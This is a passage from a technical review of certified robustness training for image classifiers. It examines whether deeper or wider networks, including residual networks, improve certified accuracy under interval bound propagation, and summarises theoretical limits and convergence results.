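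The number of networks on a front is a crude measure of quality. A network belongs to the front even if it is only a hundredth of a point better than the next one, and Kaulen and colleagues trained each configuration only once during the search. They note that chance can put a network on the front or keep it off. A single CNN5 could easily be there by luck.

### The time limit and the search

Kaulen and colleagues call this comparison preliminary, mainly because they gave the verifier only 300 seconds per image. They warn that the limit may favour smaller networks, which take less time to verify. The average verification times for networks trained with SABR and MTL-IBP give a rough idea of how large this effect could be.

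| Network | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 10.6 s | 9.3 s |
| Narrow CNN7 | 14.0 s | 16.6 s |
| CNN9 | 18.9 s | 13.6 s |
| Wide CNN7 | 21.4 s | 14.0 s |

Every image that reaches the limit takes 300 seconds, so an average of 21.4 seconds means at most 7.1% of the images timed out. For CNN5 trained with SABR, the maximum is 3.5%. More time could raise the certified accuracy of the wide networks by several points at most, which is more than CNN5 could gain. The true effect is surely smaller, because solved images also take time and some unsolved ones aren't robust. With MTL-IBP, wide CNN7 took less time than narrow CNN7, so the limit doesn't always disadvantage larger networks.

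Reducing the standard CNN7's time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds lowered certified accuracies, but most of the same configurations stayed on the front, which is reassuring. Kaulen and colleagues didn't repeat this check for the other architectures.

The five networks may also have had different time limits. Elsewhere, Kaulen and colleagues give a limit of 1,000 seconds for standard CNN7 on CIFAR-10 and 300 seconds for the additional architectures. If they used the longer runs in the comparison, standard CNN7 had an advantage over both the smaller and larger networks, and its strong result with SABR would be less impressive.

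The search may have favoured networks with tight bounds. Complete verification is too slow to run for every candidate, so the search ranked candidates by how many images faster, incomplete methods could certify. For standard CNN7 at 2/255, this ranking agreed only partly with the final one. Among the configurations that went on to complete verification, the rank correlation (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.67 for SABR and 0.33 for MTL-IBP. A deeper or wider network with looser bounds would depend more on complete verification, so the search could have discarded some of that network's best configurations.

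Choosing settings on the test images also makes small differences between the architectures less reliable, even if it inflates all five results by similar amounts. At a certified accuracy of 64%, sampling error alone on 10,000 test images gives a standard error of about half a percentage point. Comparing two networks on the same images gives a somewhat more precise estimate of their difference, but the search used those images to pick the winners from hundreds of candidates.

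Wider networks do well in most comparisons, but a carefully tuned standard CNN7 can usually come close, so the case for them is modest. Fewer experiments have tested deeper networks, but none found a benefit beyond seven layers.

### Width and depth under adversarial training

Wider networks have a more mixed record when training uses no interval bounds. In *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained 34-layer networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's predictions under attack. They separated robustness into two parts, correct classification and stability. An image is stable if no allowed perturbation changes the network's prediction, and robust if it is also classified correctly.

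Wider networks classified more images correctly but were stable on fewer when the penalty weight was held fixed. The two effects nearly cancelled, and a network widened fivefold was slightly more robust than one widened tenfold. Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to larger local Lipschitz constants, which are upper bounds on how fast the output can change near an image. They recommend a larger penalty weight for wider networks.

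Some of Mao and colleagues' results show a similar pattern, although they present their findings as a contrast because width helped certified accuracy. Doubling the width of the IBP-R network raised natural accuracy by 2.0 points and certified accuracy by 1.2, so the certified share of correctly classified images fell slightly, from 77.6% to 77.1%. With IBP at 8/255, that share fell from 72.2% to 71.0%, enough to lower certified accuracy. In both cases the wider network classified more images correctly, and a stronger interval term might have preserved more of that gain.

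Theoretical results on depth are also mixed. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) study average robustness, which concerns typical perturbations rather than the worst one. They prove that width improves it in over-parameterized networks but harms it in under-parameterized ones. In the lazy regime, where training barely moves the weights from their starting values, depth helps with the standard LeCun initialization but hurts with the standard He and neural tangent kernel initializations. Interval training moves the weights far from their starting values, so these results on depth don't directly apply to it.

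## Training residual networks with interval losses

In the depth experiment, plain networks stopped improving at seven layers. Either interval training restricts the weights of deeper networks too much, or deep plain networks are hard to optimize. Skip connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output, overcame the optimization problem in ordinary image classifiers. A network built from such blocks is a residual network, or ResNet. If difficult optimization is the only reason deeper interval-trained networks don't improve, skip connections should help them too.

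### Intervals through a skip connection

A residual block computes y = x + g(x), where the branch g usually contains two or three convolutions with normalization and ReLU. The derivative of the block is 1 + g′(x), so the gradient can reach earlier blocks even where g′ is close to zero. If the branch outputs zero, the block passes on both its input and the input's interval bounds unchanged. A plain convolution can also copy its input, but gradient descent has to find the weights that do this.

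IBP computes one interval for x and another for g(x), then adds them. The radii add as if the two terms could vary independently, although g(x) depends on x.

Let x have radius ε and let g(x) = −x/2. The block computes y = x + g(x) = x/2, so the true radius is 0.5ε. IBP adds the radii of x and g(x) to get 1.5ε, so τ, the true radius divided by the interval radius, is 1/3. After eight such blocks, the true radius is ε/256 and the interval radius is about 25.6ε, so τ is 1/3⁸ = 1/6,561. With g(x) = +x/2, both radii grow by a factor of 1.5 in every block, and the bound is exact at any depth.

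The sign rule for linear networks explains the difference. A skip connection is a path with weight +1 from each neuron to its copy in the next block. A branch opposes this path if it lowers a neuron as that neuron rises. If the branch is a single linear layer with weights W, IBP can avoid the conflict by treating x + Wx as one layer with weights I + W, where I is the identity matrix. IBP can't do this when the branch has a ReLU between two convolutions.

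A skip connection also never narrows a box, because the branch's radius can't be negative. A plain layer can shrink its box with small weights, but a residual block needs a later ReLU or normalization to do this, or weights on the shortcut itself, which many ResNets use where the image resolution changes. In the example with g(x) = −x/2, the block halves every difference between inputs, but IBP makes the box 50% wider.

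The calculation for random linear networks extends to residual networks. The example uses eight blocks of width 64, each with one random linear layer in its branch. If the branch alone would enlarge a box by an average factor of a, the layer-wise radius grows by a factor of about 1 + a per block. The last column gives the typical size of the total change the eight blocks make to an input, relative to the input's length.

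| Branch factor a | Optimal radius | Layer-wise radius | τ | Change to the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 | about 100ε | 8.8 million ε | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.9ε | 256ε | 0.015 | 0.46 |
| 1/8 | 1.35ε | 2.6ε | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The first row uses weights with a standard deviation of 1/√64, which would keep the signal about the same size in a plain linear network. Eight plain layers of the same width have a τ of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, so at this weight scale the shortcuts make the network only about five times tighter.

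Smaller branches help much more. Rescaling the weights of a plain network leaves τ unchanged, but in a residual network it changes the balance between the branch and the shortcut, whose weight stays at 1. However, small branches do little to their input. In the last row, the bounds are fairly tight, but the eight blocks together barely change it. For any fixed a, τ still falls exponentially with the number of blocks, so skip connections help gradients flow but don't make the bounds tight by themselves.

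### ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100

Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020) made an early attempt to train much deeper networks in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*. Their networks, trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, included ResNet-34, with 34 layers, and DenseNet-100, with 99. A DenseNet concatenates each layer's output with those of many later layers instead of adding them. This avoids adding radii at the shortcut, but the next convolution still combines the intervals as if they were independent.

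Their method can replace boxes with hybrid zonotopes, which track some dependencies between neurons. Each neuron has a centre, an error of its own, and coefficients for a set of error terms that it shares with other neurons. Every error term lies between −1 and 1. If x = εe, where e is a shared term, then adding the branch −x/2 to x gives 0.5εe, which is exact. A box has no shared terms, so the same sum gives an interval of radius 1.5ε. Shared terms use more memory and time, because each neuron needs one coefficient for every term.

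Mirman and colleagues control this cost with "abstract layers", which change how the bounds pass through the network without changing its ordinary outputs. A correlation layer turns the individual errors of selected neurons into shared terms. The bounds still describe the same set of values, but later layers can cancel these errors. A decorrelation layer removes shared terms and adds the absolute values of their coefficients to each neuron's own error. One configuration for a 12-layer network begins by correlating the 32 inputs with the largest upper bounds. It keeps eight shared terms after the first layer, four after the first residual block and none after the second, then correlates ten neurons before the fully connected layers.

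In networks such as ResNet-18, the intervals can grow so large that the numbers overflow before the last layer, leaving no usable loss. For such cases, Mirman and colleagues add a loss at an intermediate layer. This loss penalizes the worst overlap between each neuron's interval and those of the other neurons in that layer.

They also developed a small language for combining training objectives. Its simplest scheme mixes the ordinary loss with an interval loss. During training, the box grows to full size and the interval loss's weight rises to 0.5. A second scheme places the box around a random point near the image and starts with a very small box. A third replaces the ordinary loss with the loss at an adversarial example. Combining the last two gives a weighted sum of an adversarial loss and an interval loss, the form MTL-IBP later used. The box around a random point also resembles SABR's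 box around an adversarial example.

The table gives the configuration with the highest certified accuracy for each network.

| Network | Neurons | Parameters | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny, 12 layers | 312,000 | 18 million | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 15 million | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 15 million | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 748,000 | 25 million | 35.1% | 19.5% |
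| DenseNet-100 | 967,000 | 4.5 million | 36.4% | 21.9% |
| ResNet-Large | 639,000 | 66 million | 38.1% | 3.0% |

The deeper networks could be trained, but the shallowest did best on both measures. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the deeper ones, because Mirman and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ResNet-Tiny and SkipNet-18 and so had more chances to find good settings for those two. They also verified DenseNet-100 with boxes alone because of its size, but used the more precise hybrid zonotopes for the other networks.

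None of the main comparisons includes a plain network. For a plain network at the same radius, Shi and colleagues cite the 49.5% natural and 31.6% certified accuracy that Gowal and colleagues reported in 2018. That certified accuracy is over eight points higher than ResNet-Tiny's. But the plain network trained for 3,200 epochs with some additional adversarial training, while ResNet-Tiny and SkipNet-18 trained for 350 or 400 epochs in the comparisons between training schemes, so architecture explains at most part of the gap.

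ResNet-Large was certified on only 3.0% of CIFAR-10, whereas a network that gives the same answer for every image is correct and provably robust on 10%. Mirman and colleagues stopped training ResNet-Large after 100 epochs because each epoch took almost nine minutes. They consider it their deepest network in one sense, because even its shortest path from input to output is long. ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 have longer paths but also very short ones. Mirman and colleagues suggest that such a network could first learn a small, provably robust network along the short paths, then use the other layers only where they don't loosen the bounds too much. If so, many of DenseNet-100's layers may contribute little to its output. They didn't test this, for example by removing blocks after training.

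The objective was the main reason the deep networks could be trained. On SkipNet-18, which has 18 layers and four skip connections, the simplest scheme diverged and ended at 10.2% natural accuracy, which is about chance. Placing the boxes around random points gave 28.5% natural and 20.5% certified accuracy. Adding adversarial examples raised certified accuracy to 21.2%.

Abstract layers had mixed effects. In one comparison on ResNet-Tiny, they raised certified accuracy from 17.7% to 19.6% but made each epoch about 70% slower. On SkipNet-18, combining abstract layers with the intermediate loss raised natural accuracy by one point and lowered certified accuracy by two. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 used only one abstract layer, which correlates all neurons just before the last linear layer, so their results are weak evidence about whether tracking dependencies through the skip connections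 would help.

SkipNet-18 also lost more accuracy during training than to loose bounds at test time. After training with adversarial examples, it had 28.4% natural accuracy and withstood an attack on 23.8% of the images, so even a perfect verifier could have added at most 2.6 points to its certified accuracy.

### Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt

In 2020, Xu and colleagues reduced the computation needed to train larger networks with CROWN-IBP. The original method computes separate bounds for every class, so it needs more computation as the number of classes grows. Their technique, loss fusion, treats the loss as part of the network and bounds it directly. This brings the computation per batch close to that of ordinary training, which matters most for datasets with many classes, such as Tiny ImageNet. Their software also computes bounds for networks with arbitrary connections, including shortcuts.

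The results that Shi and colleagues cite from Xu and colleagues don't clearly show a benefit from depth. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a convolutional network reached 46.3% natural and 33.4% certified accuracy after 2,000 epochs. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, Xu and colleagues' best network reached 27.8% natural and 15.9% certified accuracy after 800 epochs, but Shi and colleagues don't name its architecture.

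Shi and colleagues also compared CNN7 with their Wide-ResNet and ResNeXt on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet. A Wide-ResNet has fewer but wider blocks than a standard ResNet, and a ResNeXt splits each branch into parallel groups of channels. The next table shows results for their full method, which uses the IBP loss, their initialization and the two warm-up penalties. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 figures are averages over five runs for CNN7 and three for the others. All certified accuracies come from interval bounds alone.

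| Benchmark | Network | Natural accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.4 | CNN7 | 97.67% | 88.97% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Wide-ResNet | 97.23% | 88.24% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | ResNeXt | 96.78% | 86.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN7 | 48.28% | 34.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide-ResNet | 48.05% | 34.09% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ResNeXt | 46.32% | 33.09% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CNN7 | 25.71% | 17.64% |
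| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Wide-ResNet | 25.41% | 17.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | ResNeXt | 21.09% | 14.22% |

CNN7 led on both measures in every case. Its lead over the Wide-ResNet is within the variation between runs on CIFAR-10, but several times larger than that variation on MNIST. With 160 epochs on CIFAR-10, plain IBP and CROWN-IBP ranked the three networks in the same order, so the ranking doesn't depend on the new initialization or penalties. On Tiny ImageNet, the only exception was the Wide-ResNet's 0.27-point lead over CNN7 under CROWN-IBP with the longer warm-up. Shi and colleagues ran each configuration on that dataset only once.

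These residual networks aren't very deep. The Wide-ResNet has three blocks, so with the usual two convolutions per block it has about nine layers, including the first convolution and the two fully connected layers. The ResNeXt has three blocks on CIFAR-10, which makes about 12 layers if each block has the usual three convolutions. The experiment therefore shows that two to five extra layers with shortcuts brought no improvement over CNN7, but it provides little evidence about networks as deep as ResNet-34.

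On Tiny ImageNet, the ResNeXt has twice as many blocks and loses the most certified accuracy, over three points. Shi and colleagues also made it much narrower there by reducing the width setting of its branches from 32 to 8, so the loss could come from the narrow layers, the added depth or both.

Shi and colleagues also removed the average pooling layer from the Wide-ResNet because it harmed the results of every training method they tried. This brings the network closer to CNN7, which has no pooling. They don't explain the harm, and average pooling doesn't create opposing paths of its own, since its weights are all positive.

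Like the depth experiment, this comparison has no control with ordinary training, so we can't tell whether interval training removed an advantage that these small, modified networks had or whether they never had one.

### Interval losses before training

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) compared the size of the IBP loss before training in CNN5, CNN7 and PreActResNet18, an 18-layer residual network that applies normalization and ReLU before each convolution. With this order, no ReLU follows the addition on the shortcut path, so nothing narrows the box there until the network changes resolution.

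The table gives the loss on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 24/255, three times the larger of the two standard radii. The four columns on the right give the share of test images that each network, after training at that radius, still classified correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks. This share is an upper limit on certified accuracy.

| Network | IBP loss before training | Exp-IBP | ForwAbs | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
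|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN5 | 1.11 × 10⁴ | 15.26% | 14.36% | 12.94% | 15.28% |
| CNN7 | 8.67 × 10⁵ | 14.50% | 14.98% | 13.29% | 16.03% |
| PreActResNet18 | 2.20 × 10¹⁶ | 13.67% | 12.92% | 12.39% | 15.83% |

A loss this large roughly equals the largest upper bound on how far a wrong class's score can exceed the correct class's score. For PreActResNet18, interval bounds put this at about 2 × 10¹⁶, although the scores of an untrained network are normally small.

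CNN7's loss is 78 times CNN5's, or a factor of about 8.8 for each of its two additional layers. Another 11 layers at that rate would multiply the loss by about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, almost exactly the measured ratio of PreActResNet18's loss to CNN7's. The match is partly luck, since the networks also differ in filter sizes and numbers of channels. Still, there is no sign here that the shortcuts slowed the growth of the box, though these figures measure the box's size and not its tightness.

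PGD-5 and PGD-10 in the table are adversarial training with attacks of five and ten steps. The other two methods add interval terms to adversarial training with a one-step attack, which takes less compute. One-step training can lead to "catastrophic overfitting", in which the network is robust to the attack used in training but fails almost completely against stronger ones. De Palma and colleagues wanted to know whether interval terms could prevent this.

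Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses, where MTL-IBP adds them:

Exp-IBP loss = (adversarial loss)^(1−α) × (IBP loss)^α

ForwAbs adds a penalty to the adversarial loss. The penalty is the total width of the output box that results from multiplying the absolute values of the weight matrices and ignoring the ReLUs. Computing it takes one extra pass through the network, about half the computation that interval bounds need.

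Both interval-based methods beat PGD-5 on every network in the table. Exp-IBP scored 2.2 points below PGD-10 on PreActResNet18 and 1.5 points below it on CNN7, and the two were nearly equal on CNN5. The best weight for Exp-IBP's interval loss rose as the networks became shallower, from α = 0.02 on PreActResNet18 to 0.2 on CNN7 and 0.4 on CNN5. De Palma and colleagues suggest that a deeper network has to give up more robustness to reduce its huge interval loss.

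However, the differences are small. Standard deviations over five runs range from 0.2 to 1.3 points, and all the accuracies are close to the 10% that a network would get by always giving the same answer. The three networks also differ in more than depth. The pattern is consistent with the explanation, but it would be stronger evidence for it at a radius where the networks perform well.

Interval-based training also fared worse on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes. On PreActResNet18, it prevented catastrophic overfitting at the largest radii but lowered average robustness at most smaller ones. On the two plain networks, neither method beat multi-step adversarial training.

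CNN7 gained more from a longer schedule of 160 epochs. On CIFAR-10 at 24/255, pure IBP training had higher accuracy under attack than PGD-10 (16.7% vs. 15.1%) but lower natural accuracy (23.5% vs. 40.0%). At 8/255, IBP had lower accuracy under attack than PGD-10 (29.4% vs. 40.1%).

De Palma and colleagues also discuss a residual network for which De Bartolomeis and colleagues reported 32.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255 after IBP training and 30.2% after adversarial training. The two methods used different schedules and optimizers. The adversarial result is also weak, since even a one-step method reached 37.8% on CNN7 in the experiments of De Palma and colleagues.

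### Certifying PreActResNet18

De Palma and colleagues tuned the losses on PreActResNet18 to certify as many held-out training images as possible at 8/255 using interval bounds. Exp-IBP reached a certified accuracy of almost 20%, while MTL-IBP and SABR certified a negligible share of images.

The size of the initial interval loss helps explain this difference. In the attack experiments at 24/255, the best α for MTL-IBP on this network was 10⁻⁸. At the initial IBP loss of 2.2 × 10¹⁶, the interval term would be about 220 million, far larger than an adversarial loss of about 2.3. Once the IBP loss has fallen to 100, the same α makes the term only 10⁻⁶, which is negligible. With Exp-IBP and α = 0.02, the initial IBP loss multiplies the total by only about 2.1, and each halving of the IBP loss reduces the total by the same proportion, whatever the size of the IBP loss.

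Raising α and the radius gradually from zero reduced this problem but didn't solve it. In the experiments at 8/255, the gradual increase allowed larger values of α and lowered the final IBP loss from 44.5 to 9.9 with MTL-IBP and from 185.5 to 69.1 with SABR. Both final losses are still far above ln 10 (about 2.3), the loss of a network that gives all ten classes the same score. A complete verifier might certify more of these images than interval bounds do, but De Palma and colleagues didn't report such a test.

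Pure IBP training failed on this network because of numerical problems, and depth was only one of the causes. The training recipe, which comes from work on fast adversarial training, lasts only 30 epochs, has no gradient clipping (a limit on the size of each update), and normally applies the full radius from the start on CIFAR-10. De Palma and colleagues name the lack of clipping as a major source of the instability, alongside depth and the lack of warm-up. Mirman and colleagues had already trained an ordinary ResNet-18 with interval losses at the same radius, using a gradual schedule, and certified 22.3% of the test images.

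For comparison, De Palma and colleagues' CNN7, trained with pure IBP and certified with interval bounds alone, reached 29.0% certified accuracy at 8/255. Training ran for 160 epochs with clipping and a gradually increasing radius, so the network's lead of about nine points over PreActResNet18 combines the effects of architecture, loss and training recipe.

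## Whether a larger network could be certified by intervals at all

None of the deeper networks in these experiments clearly beat CNN7. Interval bounds may be too crude for any network to be both accurate and certifiable with them. If suitable networks exist, they may be too large to build, or gradient descent may never find them.

### Networks with nearly exact intervals

ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. This classical result doesn't cover interval bounds, but Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, proved a version that does. Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any error δ above zero. Then there is a ReLU network such that, for every input box in the set,

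[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ the network's output interval ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ]

where l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on the box. The interval overshoots the true range by at most δ at each end.

The construction relies on using ReLU to clip intervals. Baader and colleagues take as an example a ramp that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls to 0 at x = 1 and stays there. Two ways to compute it are:

1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)

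ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

For x between 0 and 2, IBP gives a range of −1 to 2 for the first network. For the second, it gives 0 to 1, which is the exact range. The outer ReLU in the second network cuts off everything below zero.

The general construction has four steps:

1. Cut the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. A slice contributes nothing where f is below it and its full height where f is above it.
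2. Lay a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For each slice, find the grid-aligned boxes on which f lies above the slice. For each of these boxes, build a "bump", a small network that outputs 1 on the box and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
4. Add up each slice's bumps, clip the sum at 1 and multiply it by δ/2. Then add all the slices to the minimum of f.

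If f is well above a slice throughout an input box, that input box lies inside one of the slice's grid boxes, so one bump has the interval 1 to 1. The other bumps can only add to the sum, so after clipping it is exactly 1. If f is well below the slice throughout the box, every bump is exactly 0. Only the two slices nearest each end of the true range can add error, and each is δ/2 high, so the error at each end is at most δ.

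The theorem also applies to classifiers. If a trained network robustly classifies a finite set of images at some radius, the correct class leads by at least some positive margin everywhere in the boxes around those images. When δ is smaller than that margin, the theorem yields another network that classifies the same images correctly and that IBP can certify on all of them. Even for the PGD-trained network in *CTBENCH* that was practically impossible to certify, some other network has interval certificates for every test image that the PGD-trained network classifies robustly. At a fixed radius, interval bounds therefore don't by themselves limit certified accuracy.

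These proofs assume exact real numbers, and some of the weights they need may be too large for a computer's floating-point format. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, proved a corresponding theorem for floating-point networks. For any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, there is a network whose intervals exactly match the range of the function rounded to floating-point numbers. This holds even without an activation function, because rounding makes the layers slightly nonlinear. A network that computes with its own rounding errors has little in common with a trained classifier, so an existence proof gives little guidance on which architectures are practical.

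### How large the networks must be

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the existence theorem to most common activation functions and gave a way to build a bump from fewer neurons. With m inputs, the new bump needs 4m + 2 ReLU neurons, compared with 10m − 3 in the original construction. For a CIFAR-10 image, the new bump needs 12,290 neurons.

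One such bump per image would be enough to certify all 50,000 training images if the boxes around images of different classes are far enough apart. The network would have about 614 million neurons, roughly 2,700 times as many as CNN7. It would be useless on new images, because most of them would lie outside every bump.

Approximating a classifier on all possible images takes a grid over the whole input space. Even a grid that divided each colour value's range in two would have 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their construction grows exponentially and ask whether an efficient one could exist.

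They answer this by studying an easier task, finding the output's range to within δ for a given network whose inputs and single output all lie between 0 and 1. If δ is at least 1/2, the range "from 1/2 to 1/2" is always close enough. For any smaller δ, the task is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network whose largest output is above 1/2 + δ if some assignment of the variables makes the formula true, and at most 1/2 − δ otherwise. An estimate of the range to within δ is therefore enough to determine whether the formula can be true.

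If a fast method could convert any network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, one could convert the network for a formula and run IBP once to find out whether the formula is satisfiable. Such a method therefore can't exist unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

This result limits how fast a general conversion method can run, but it doesn't limit how small a suitable network can be. It also concerns the worst case, and networks that classify photographs may be easier to convert than networks that encode logic puzzles. Training also doesn't have to reproduce a given network, since it can produce any function that classifies well.

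*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) gives bounds on the network size needed for robustness, and they hold however one proves the network robust. A network can reach zero robust training error on N examples of d values each with a number of parameters proportional to Nd, the same scaling as one bump per image. Low robust error on new examples can require a number of parameters exponential in d, even if a linear function can separate the classes. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number is exponential in k instead.

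For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 154 million, roughly nine times CNN7's parameter count, but the bound doesn't specify the constant factor. The exponential bounds are also worst cases, and nobody can calculate a network size from them without knowing k and the constants. They make it plausible that robust classification needs very large networks, but they don't show that CNN7 is too small.

### Three points on a line

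Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that interval certification can fail on just three points. The network should give a negative score at −2 and 2 and a positive score at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the boxes around them don't touch at any radius below 1. Yet no feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its depth, width or connections, has interval bounds that certify all three points at every radius below 1.

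A simple candidate is 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. It classifies all three points robustly at every radius below 1. On the box of radius r around 0, each ReLU ranges from 0 to r, so IBP bounds the score between 1 − 2r and 1, while the true minimum is 1 − r. IBP therefore certifies the middle point only at radii below 0.5. At the outer points, only one ReLU is active and the bounds are exact.

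A flat top helps. Consider the network

1 − k ReLU(x − s) − k ReLU(−x − s), with k = 1/(1 − s)

Its score is 1 between −s and s and still crosses zero at −1 and 1. On a box inside the flat part, both ReLUs output exactly 0 and nothing is lost. IBP certifies the middle point at radii below 1 − 1/(2k):

| Half-width s of the flat top | Slope k | IBP certifies the middle point below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
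| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 |

Steeper slopes bring the limit arbitrarily close to 1, but it never reaches 1. In the general proof, a continuous score that is correct at every radius below 1 must be zero at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, there is a box strictly between them whose interval contains that output. So some box strictly between −1 and 1 has an interval containing zero. Any box around 0 that contains this box also has an interval containing zero, so certification fails at some radius below 1.

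This doesn't contradict the existence theorem, which fixes δ before choosing the network. The three-point impossibility result requires a single network to handle every radius up to 1, where the correct class's lead shrinks to zero, so any fixed δ is eventually too large. Benchmarks set the radius in advance, so the impossibility result doesn't limit the accuracy they measure. Mirman and colleagues present it as an explanation for the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't explain a gap at one fixed radius.

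Requiring exact bounds is much stricter than requiring nearly exact ones. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, show that ReLU networks can compute any monotone piecewise linear function of one variable with exact intervals, again by clipping. No ReLU network can do this for |x|, or for the maximum of two inputs, even though the maximum is monotone in each input. Propagation invariance is therefore impossible for some very simple functions, but certification at a fixed radius doesn't require it.

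Mirman and colleagues also prove a limit on networks with one hidden layer that does apply at a fixed radius. The points lie 2 apart on a line, with labels alternating between 1 and −1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. For any radius α above 0 and up to 1, interval bounds cannot certify such a network at ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. At α = 0.1, they cannot certify 25 or more points, even though the boxes around neighbouring points are 1.8 apart.

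Extra width doesn't help, because a ReLU that switches on at one point stays on at all the points beyond it. Neurons that switch on further along have to cancel its growing output, but IBP adds the widths of their intervals even when the outputs cancel. Networks with one hidden layer can classify any number of such points robustly, so the limit comes from the interval bounds.

A second hidden layer removes the limit. For a point p with label 1 and α = 0.1, the function

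ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − p − 0.1) − ReLU(p − 0.1 − x))

is 1 throughout the point's box and 0 throughout the box of every other point, and IBP finds both values exactly. Doubling the sum of these functions and subtracting 1 gives the right label on every box. Depth achieves something here that no amount of width can. But the improvement comes from going from one hidden layer to two, and CNN7 already has six.

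### Convergence of IBP training

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied whether gradient descent finds certifiable networks. Their network has one layer of m hidden ReLU neurons and separates two classes by the sign of its output:

output = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ ReLU(wᵣ · x)

The first-layer weights wᵣ start as independent normal variables. The output weights aᵣ are set randomly to 1 or −1 and stay fixed. Training minimizes the IBP loss by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The theorem also assumes that no two training examples can become multiples of each other within their boxes.

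Under these assumptions, training reaches zero robust training error with probability at least 1 − q, which means that IBP certifies every training example. For n examples of d values each, the final inequality of the proof gives these conditions, leaving out constant factors:

ε < q²λ² / (d^2.5 n⁴)

√m > d^1.5 n⁴ / (q²λ² − ε d^2.5 n⁴)

(The printed theorem differs slightly and has a plus sign where the proof has a minus.) The number λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that compares how the examples affect the weights of the random network. It determines how fast the loss falls. A further upper limit on ε keeps most neurons from switching on or off during training.

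Width has two opposing effects in the proof. A network of width m can train for a time that grows like √m before any neuron's weights move far from their starting values. But a wider random network also has a larger output box, so the interval part of the starting loss grows like ε√m and training needs correspondingly more time. If ε is below a threshold, the time available exceeds the time needed once the network is wide enough, and training converges. Above that threshold, the proof fails at any width.

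Wang and colleagues tested their theory on the digits 2 and 5 from MNIST, about 11,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For these images λ is at most about 784, so the first condition requires ε to be below roughly 10⁻¹⁷, ignoring constants. But the same formulas require more than 10²⁹ neurons even for ordinary training (ε = 0), and far smaller networks learn to separate two digits. The conditions are sufficient but far from necessary, so they don't predict where training will fail.

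In the experiment, training failed at a radius of 0.04. The error was still far from zero with 80,000 hidden neurons, the most that fitted on the graphics card. At larger radii, networks with 2,000 and 5,000 neurons did no better than random guessing. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, but they trained without the usual gradual increase in ε. When trained with that increase, CNN7 certifies over 98% of MNIST test images at a radius of 0.1. The failure at 0.04 is therefore not a general limit of IBP training, although CNN7 also differs in depth, convolutions and normalization.

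The theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, so it doesn't show whether a seven-layer network would gain from more layers. It also covers only training examples, and a network with one bump per training image would satisfy it without recognizing any new image. Finally, the weights in the theorem stay close to their random starting values, unlike those in practical IBP training.

Larger networks could still bring gains, since suitable ones exist at any fixed radius and no theorem shows that they must be impractically large for photographs. But training has not been proven to find them, and the measured gains from width have been small.

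## Whether tighter bounds or weaker interval losses would make depth useful

If loose interval bounds keep deeper networks from improving, training with tighter bounds or giving the interval bounds less influence on the loss might help. Both approaches have raised certified accuracy on networks of a given size. They would make depth useful only if they also made a network of more than seven layers better than an equally well-tuned CNN7.

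### Linear bounds

IBP bounds each neuron with two numbers. CROWN (Zhang et al., 2018) instead uses two linear functions of the network's input, so its bounds can account for terms that depend on the same input. Such bounds are called linear relaxations.

CROWN needs no approximation for a linear layer or for a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the box. For an unstable ReLU with an input v between l and u, it uses:

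upper bound: u(v − l)/(u − l)

lower bound: v if u is larger than |l|, otherwise 0

The upper bound is the straight line joining the two ends of the ReLU's graph. To bound an output, CROWN starts at the last layer and works backwards, replacing each neuron with its upper or lower bound according to the sign of its weight, until only inputs remain.

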